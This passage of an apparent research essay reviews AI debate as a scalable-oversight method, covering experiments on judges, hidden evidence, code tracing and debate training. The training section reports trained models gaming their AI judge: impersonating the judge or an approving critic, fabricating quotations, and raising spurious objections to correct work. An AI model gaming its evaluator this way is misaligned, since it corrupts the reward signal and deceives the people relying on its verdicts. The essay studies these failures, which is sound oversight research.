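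This is limited evidence about debate because nobody was lying, there was no judge, and the 5% comes from participants' own predictions of how they would change their minds. The project also chose people who still disagreed strongly. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if a single question could have resolved most of the participants' disagreement, they would probably have disagreed less already. So we can't infer from the study how often disputes lack a good near-term test, but it does show that informed people can search for one for weeks and find very little.

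Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and nobody seems to have published an early resolution of the METR question. Results are available from an earlier tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records would have done little to help a judge decide which group to trust about 2100.

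Scientists who work with their opponents report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One of them explained that their studies had shown when each side's intuition was right. These scholars could often run an experiment together, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do, though the survey doesn't establish that this explains the difference.

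### Letting the judge say "I don't know"

The simplest response is to let the judge decline to choose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions letting the judge ignore debates that are suspicious or uninformative. This would be useful in training, because judges who have to guess may pick the answer they like. If judges with nothing to check tend to prefer the more reassuring answer, debaters will learn to give reassuring answers.

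But dishonest debaters will want a draw whenever debate is working. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the judge picks the right side 80% of the time, a liar can expect

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

points from a verdict, so the liar should try to persuade the judge that nobody can know the answer.

The judge can therefore treat "nobody can check this" as a claim that needs defending. If Bob says it about the committee's lunch, Alice can refute him with a single discriminating consequence. For example, she might suggest checking whether any members bought shares in the other company the next morning. If the judge can get the brokerage records and agrees that such a purchase is more likely if the committee discussed the merger, Bob is wrong and the debate should continue. If neither debater thinks of the shares, though, the judge will declare an unnecessary draw.

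Rewarding debaters for expressing uncertainty can also make them less honest. In the dispute over 11 ballots, a debater who answers "50%" beats one who gives the correct answer, because the judge's final estimate is 50%. Both debaters know how everyone voted, so the winner has described the judge's ignorance instead of the facts. A better rule would let a debater say "the number was odd, but I can't prove it to you" without penalty. The judge would have no reason to believe the debater, but the rule at least wouldn't train debaters to feign ignorance.

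### Making the claimant prove it

Another response is to reject any claim that its supporter can't prove. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) develop this rule for a person questioning a single language model. The person accepts the model's claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or if time runs out first.

A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to satisfy 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a bad schedule fails with a probability of at least 1/20. If it breaks only one requirement, the organiser would need 59 random checks to reduce its chance of passing them all below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements.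 But if a bad schedule always breaks at least five of them, 11 random checks are enough.

More checks also give a good schedule more chances to fail by mistake. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a good schedule has about a 90% chance of passing 11 checks, but only about a 55% chance of passing 59.

When nothing within the judge's reach depends on the answer, no check can expose a false claim, so none of them count. The judge then rejects the claim whether or not it is true. This doesn't beat the limit of one half, because the verdict is right only if the claim is false, but it lets us choose in advance which mistake we would rather make. If wrongly accepting that a drug is safe is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we should accept it only if we are more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure.

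This works less well when both debaters make positive claims. Suppose Alice says the committee discussed the merger, Bob says it talked only about football, and neither can prove it. If Alice has the burden of proof, the judge proceeds as if the committee talked about football, and if Bob has it, as if the committee discussed the merger. The verdict then depends on who has the burden, which is a bad way to decide what to believe, though it may be acceptable for a court, which has to act.

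### Extending the judge's reach

If a trace exists, the judge can sometimes pay to examine it. The bound gives a rough idea of how much this is worth. A check with δ = 0.6 can raise a judge's accuracy from 50% to 80%, so it prevents a wrong verdict in 30% of cases. If a wrong verdict costs $100,000, the check is worth up to $30,000. A new measurement that the liar didn't expect is especially useful against a lie built to fit the old ones.

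In other cases, somebody has already made the measurement, but the judge can't see it or doesn't trust the debater's account of it. The signed laboratory results that Chiesa and colleagues proposed in October 2026 can help here. A liar can't produce a signature for a result the laboratory never gave, so they can no longer imitate an honest debater who has a signed result, and the proof about two worlds doesn't apply.

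Chiesa and colleagues also prove that, with signatures and standard cryptographic tools, a single AI system can quickly convince someone of a claim without revealing the confidential data behind it. The company with the secret molecule could show that the molecule passed every test without disclosing its structure. Unlike debate, this doesn't require an honest opponent. For a database, the signer could be secure hardware instead of a person.

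A genuine signature doesn't stop a debater from choosing which results to show. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a company that runs the test 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one signed pass. The judge needs a way to find out about the failures, such as a rule that the laboratory must number its results and publish how many it has signed.

The laboratory also can't sign a result it never recorded. A speakerphone that recorded and signed every conversation would have settled the argument about the committee's lunch, but only if somebody had installed it beforehand.

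## What debate experiments show about checkable evidence

Experimenters have to know the right answer to measure whether a debate reached it, so they pick questions with established answers. They then either hide the evidence from the judge or choose a judge who can't easily work out the answer alone. The studies differ mainly in how much the judge can check during the debate.

### Quotations from a hidden story

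Most of the early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, argue over hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software highlighted as verbatim. These quotations were the only thing the judge could check, like the revealed pixels in the MNIST experiment.

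In the comparison condition, consultancy, the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and quoted 61% as much evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Many of the mistakes involved evidence the judge never saw. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage. In consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

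Judges also stopped too soon. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who was 84% sure of the right answer had to become about 87% sure to offset the penalty for another round. In 33% of the wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond.

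A debater in this game can quote a passage that nearly states the answer. They can also derive a consequence, for example by arguing that a captain who knew about the mutiny would never have handed over his keys, then quoting the passage where he does. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so debaters probably had to derive some consequences. But the experiment had no condition in which debaters could quote but not argue, so we can't tell how much quoting and arguing each contributed to the 84%.

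In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weaker results in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. The hidden-story results are therefore good evidence that two opponents can find the relevant parts of a long text for somebody who hasn't read it, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when no passage settles the question.

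### Citations the judge can't open

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied more realistic disputes, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had compared with scientific papers. One example is the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. For each claim, one copy of GPT-4o argued that it was true and another that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question both copies after each round.

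The debaters received web sources on both sides, including misinformation, and could cite any of them. The judges couldn't open the sources. GPT-4o had also expanded the search results into longer passages before the debaters saw them, so even a faithful quotation might not match the original wording. The judges therefore couldn't verify citations, but they could check the arguments against each other and against what they already knew.

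The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
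| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe whatever the consultant said. Judges sided with the consultant in about 73% of sessions, calculated from the counts that Rahman and colleagues report. They were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, but in only 37% when the consultant was wrong. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, half the judges gave it up. An opposing debater protects judges from this, even if neither side offers anything the judge can verify.

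The 10-point gap between debate and consultancy probably overstates the effect. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two groups started out about equally accurate, so the 51 don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at evaluating arguments, and they had already practised judging. The improvement within debates, from 63.2% to 70.1%, doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy.

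Judges were also still overconfident after a debate. Their Brier score was 0.231, better than the 0.335 after consultancy but only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

This study comes closest to measuring whether debaters derive consequences or only cite evidence. Two AI models classified the persuasion strategies in each debate. Both found "conflicting evidence" in about two thirds of debates, but found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. Critical thinking, a category that might include some derived consequences, appeared in about a quarter. The categories come from research on persuasion and weren't designed to separate deriving consequences from citing evidence, so the results are only a hint that debaters mostly cited evidence.

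When the researchers gave GPT-4o the profile of one of the human participants, it judged more accurately than people did, at 78.5%. It may have read some of the relevant science in training, which would have let it check more of the evidence.

### Programs the judge could trace

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), an AI "proposer" solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decides whether it is correct. All three see the problem and the proposed solution, but none of them sees the correct answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems, whose solutions they graded with hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids of coloured cells. The judge couldn't run a program, but could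 trace it line by line.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. An AI reviewer also read a sample of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking rather than summarising what the debaters said.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
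|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and simpler instructions for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3. In the two failures, the judge did its own checking less often after a critic had spoken. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so the judge had little to learn from them. With five pairings, and both problems always appearing together, we can't say which one mattered more. Nobody compared the AI reviewer's labels with a person's.

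The transcripts contain the clearest example of a derived consequence in any of these experiments. In one problem, the task is to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a target s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. With three points, the total is at least 5, because the root's subtree contains all three points and the other two subtrees contain at least one each. The proposed program rejected only targets below n, so it accepted the impossible target s = 3.

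Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the total can never be below 2n − 1. The judge worked through this argument, then made up a test that neither debater had run, with n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5 when it should have reported that no tree has a total of 3, so the judge correctly rejected it.

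But a checkable consequence doesn't help a judge who doesn't carry out the check. In a debate with the smaller gpt-oss judge, the critic correctly warned that a short program fails when its input is 0. The program prints 4 when it should print 1. The critic misreported the output as 0, but tracing the program would still have shown that the program was wrong. The judge instead wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program doesn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

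Stronger judges also made mistakes of this kind. The Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled two debaters who agreed that a program was correct, because it thought it had found a bug that the line before it prevents. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the code debates, sometimes because they skipped a step when tracing a program. A judge that traces a program without running it can get the result wrong even if nobody has faked anything. Running the programs would have settled these disputes almost at once, but none of the formats let the judge do that, so we don't know how much it would have helped.

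Two further results limit what we can conclude about longer debates. The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge found more of the errors by itself.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

The same researchers had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the hidden tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program.

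Many of these verdicts may have been right. One task specified a series covering 1 to 10 January, including both end dates, which makes ten days, but the hidden test accepted only nine. Both debaters' programs gave ten, so they failed the test even though the judge had approved them. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

When the researchers reviewed the collection, they flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%), most often a description with more than one reasonable reading. The judge could not have anticipated a fault in a test it never saw. The experimenters' own answers also rest on an auxiliary assumption, that the tests measure what the task asks for.

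### Debate training without tools

In all these studies, the AI debaters followed instructions and could not learn what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model by rewarding it for winning debates, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

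Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes that her answer is correct, and Bob's is the remaining share. None of the models can search, run code or use a calculator, so the judge can check only what it can work out from the text. The main results come from four training runs with Bob and three comparison runs without him, on a private set of problems.

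Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or an approving Bob in about 90% of her solutions, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference in peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

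An example from the training without Bob shows what a critic could have added. A boss brings a secretary nine letters in order during the day, putting each on top of the pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice said 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, and she assumed that letter 9 always comes next. The judge agreed. But if Alice were right, every afternoon would start with letter 9. Suppose letter 7 is waiting and the boss hasn't brought letter 9 yet. The secretary can type letter 7 first, so 128 is too low. (The correct answer is 704.)

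Bob found a checkable consequence in another problem, about the ratios x/y, y/z and z/x of three positive numbers. Alice's answer required these ratios to add up to about 3.62. Bob replied that, with this sum, the equation whose solutions should be the three ratios has only one real solution, so no such numbers exist. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against Alice. Her answer was about 15.86 and the correct answer is about 15.97, so a rough estimate would not have exposed the error.

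One instruction told the judge how to treat claims it couldn't look up. Alice could use standard undergraduate results, but if she cited an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without a complete proof, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect. This puts the burden of proof on Alice and stops her from winning with an invented theorem, but she also loses if she reaches the right answer by citing a real theorem without proving it. The judge's prompts include this instruction both with and without Bob, so we can't determine its effect by comparing the two.

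Even if Bob shows that a step in Alice's argument is false, that may not settle the dispute, because a bad argument can reach a correct answer. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and may still have to solve the problem to do so.

Bob learned to attack nearly all correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them, sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution. These bluffs often worked, even though the judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable.

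Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless researchers restrict them. Before the team limited the length of critiques, Bob won almost every debate by writing more and more. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

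Bob also learned to recognize the truth more easily than to demonstrate it. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

### The same facts, presented differently

Presentation may matter more when a judge can't check the facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far presentation can move a verdict. Two AI debaters who knew a detective story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The rules forbade the debaters to invent facts, but the judges hadn't read the story and couldn't look anything up. The study used 369 human judges, who each judged one debate.

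In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's speeches to exploit a common bias in human judgment. Half of these alterations favoured the true accusation and half the false one. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points compared with the unaltered debates (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is close to the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy in the studies with human judges, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

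The effect would probably be smaller in practice. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and all 68 debates came from four stories. None of the four kinds of alteration had a statistically significant effect by itself. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not object to the alterations. Because no judge could consult the story, the study does not show whether a few look-ups would have protected the judges.

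### The missing experiment

Debaters in these studies sometimes derived new consequences and sometimes only pointed to existing evidence, but no study isolates the effect of this difference. The best examples of derived consequences come from code and mathematics, where the judge can follow every step by reasoning alone. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested derived consequences by varying what the judge can look up while keeping the questions and debaters the same. The programming study replaced the judge with a stronger model, which changed the judge's ability but not its access to evidence.

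In a suitable experiment, researchers could write a year of records for a fictional office, including door logs, invoices, phone bills and calendars, and prepare questions such as whether the committee met on 3 March. For each question, they would lock away any document that answers it directly. The debaters would read everything, while the judge would start without any of the records. Since the office is fictional, neither the debaters nor the judge could have learned about it in training.

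The same debaters would argue each question under three sets of rules, with a new judge each time:

- **Derived consequences allowed.** A debater may say "if the committee met, the door log should list its members" and ask for that page.
- **Derived consequences forbidden.** Debaters may describe the disputed event and quote records that mention it, but may not argue from what else would be true. A moderator removes any sentence that does.
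- **Records without the reasoning.** The debaters follow the second set of rules, but the judge also receives every page that the debaters requested under the first, with no explanation of why it matters.

The researchers would also vary the judge's reach, allowing no look-ups, two or ten. Software would fetch the pages, so that no debater could alter them. (The third set of rules needs at least one look-up.)

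If derived consequences help because the judge can check them, allowing them should help much more with ten look-ups than with none. If they help just as much with none, judges are probably rewarding whichever side sounds more rigorous. If judges do equally well with the records alone, the debaters helped by finding the evidence, and their explanations added little.

Some questions should have answers that leave no trace in the judge's archive. The judge's accuracy on these questions should stay near 50%, and a good judge should report about 50% confidence. Higher accuracy would mean that the liars were giving themselves away or that the researchers had missed a trace.

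The liar needs a fair chance too. It should read the archive in advance, know how many look-ups the judge has, and prepare the false story that best fits the records. Both debaters should then commit to their stories before they learn which pages the judge will open. Otherwise the experiment might show only that unprepared liars lose.

Because the researchers wrote the archive, they could also work out why the judge reached each wrong verdict. They would know whether any record contradicted the lie. The transcript would show whether the honest debater mentioned that record, whether the judge accepted the inference, whether the liar managed to change the story, and whether the judge read the page correctly. Existing studies report some of these failures, but not all of them for the same debates.

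An experiment needs about 290 debates in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy. Detecting that derived consequences help by 10 points more with ten look-ups than with none takes about 600 debates in each of four conditions, or 2,400 in total, and more if many debates share a question. A debate between Claude Opus models costs about $1.55 according to the programming and puzzle study, so 2,400 would cost roughly $3,700. Paying human judges the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid would add about $11,000. Writing a consistent archive, with traces of some events and none of others, would probably take more effort than running the debates.
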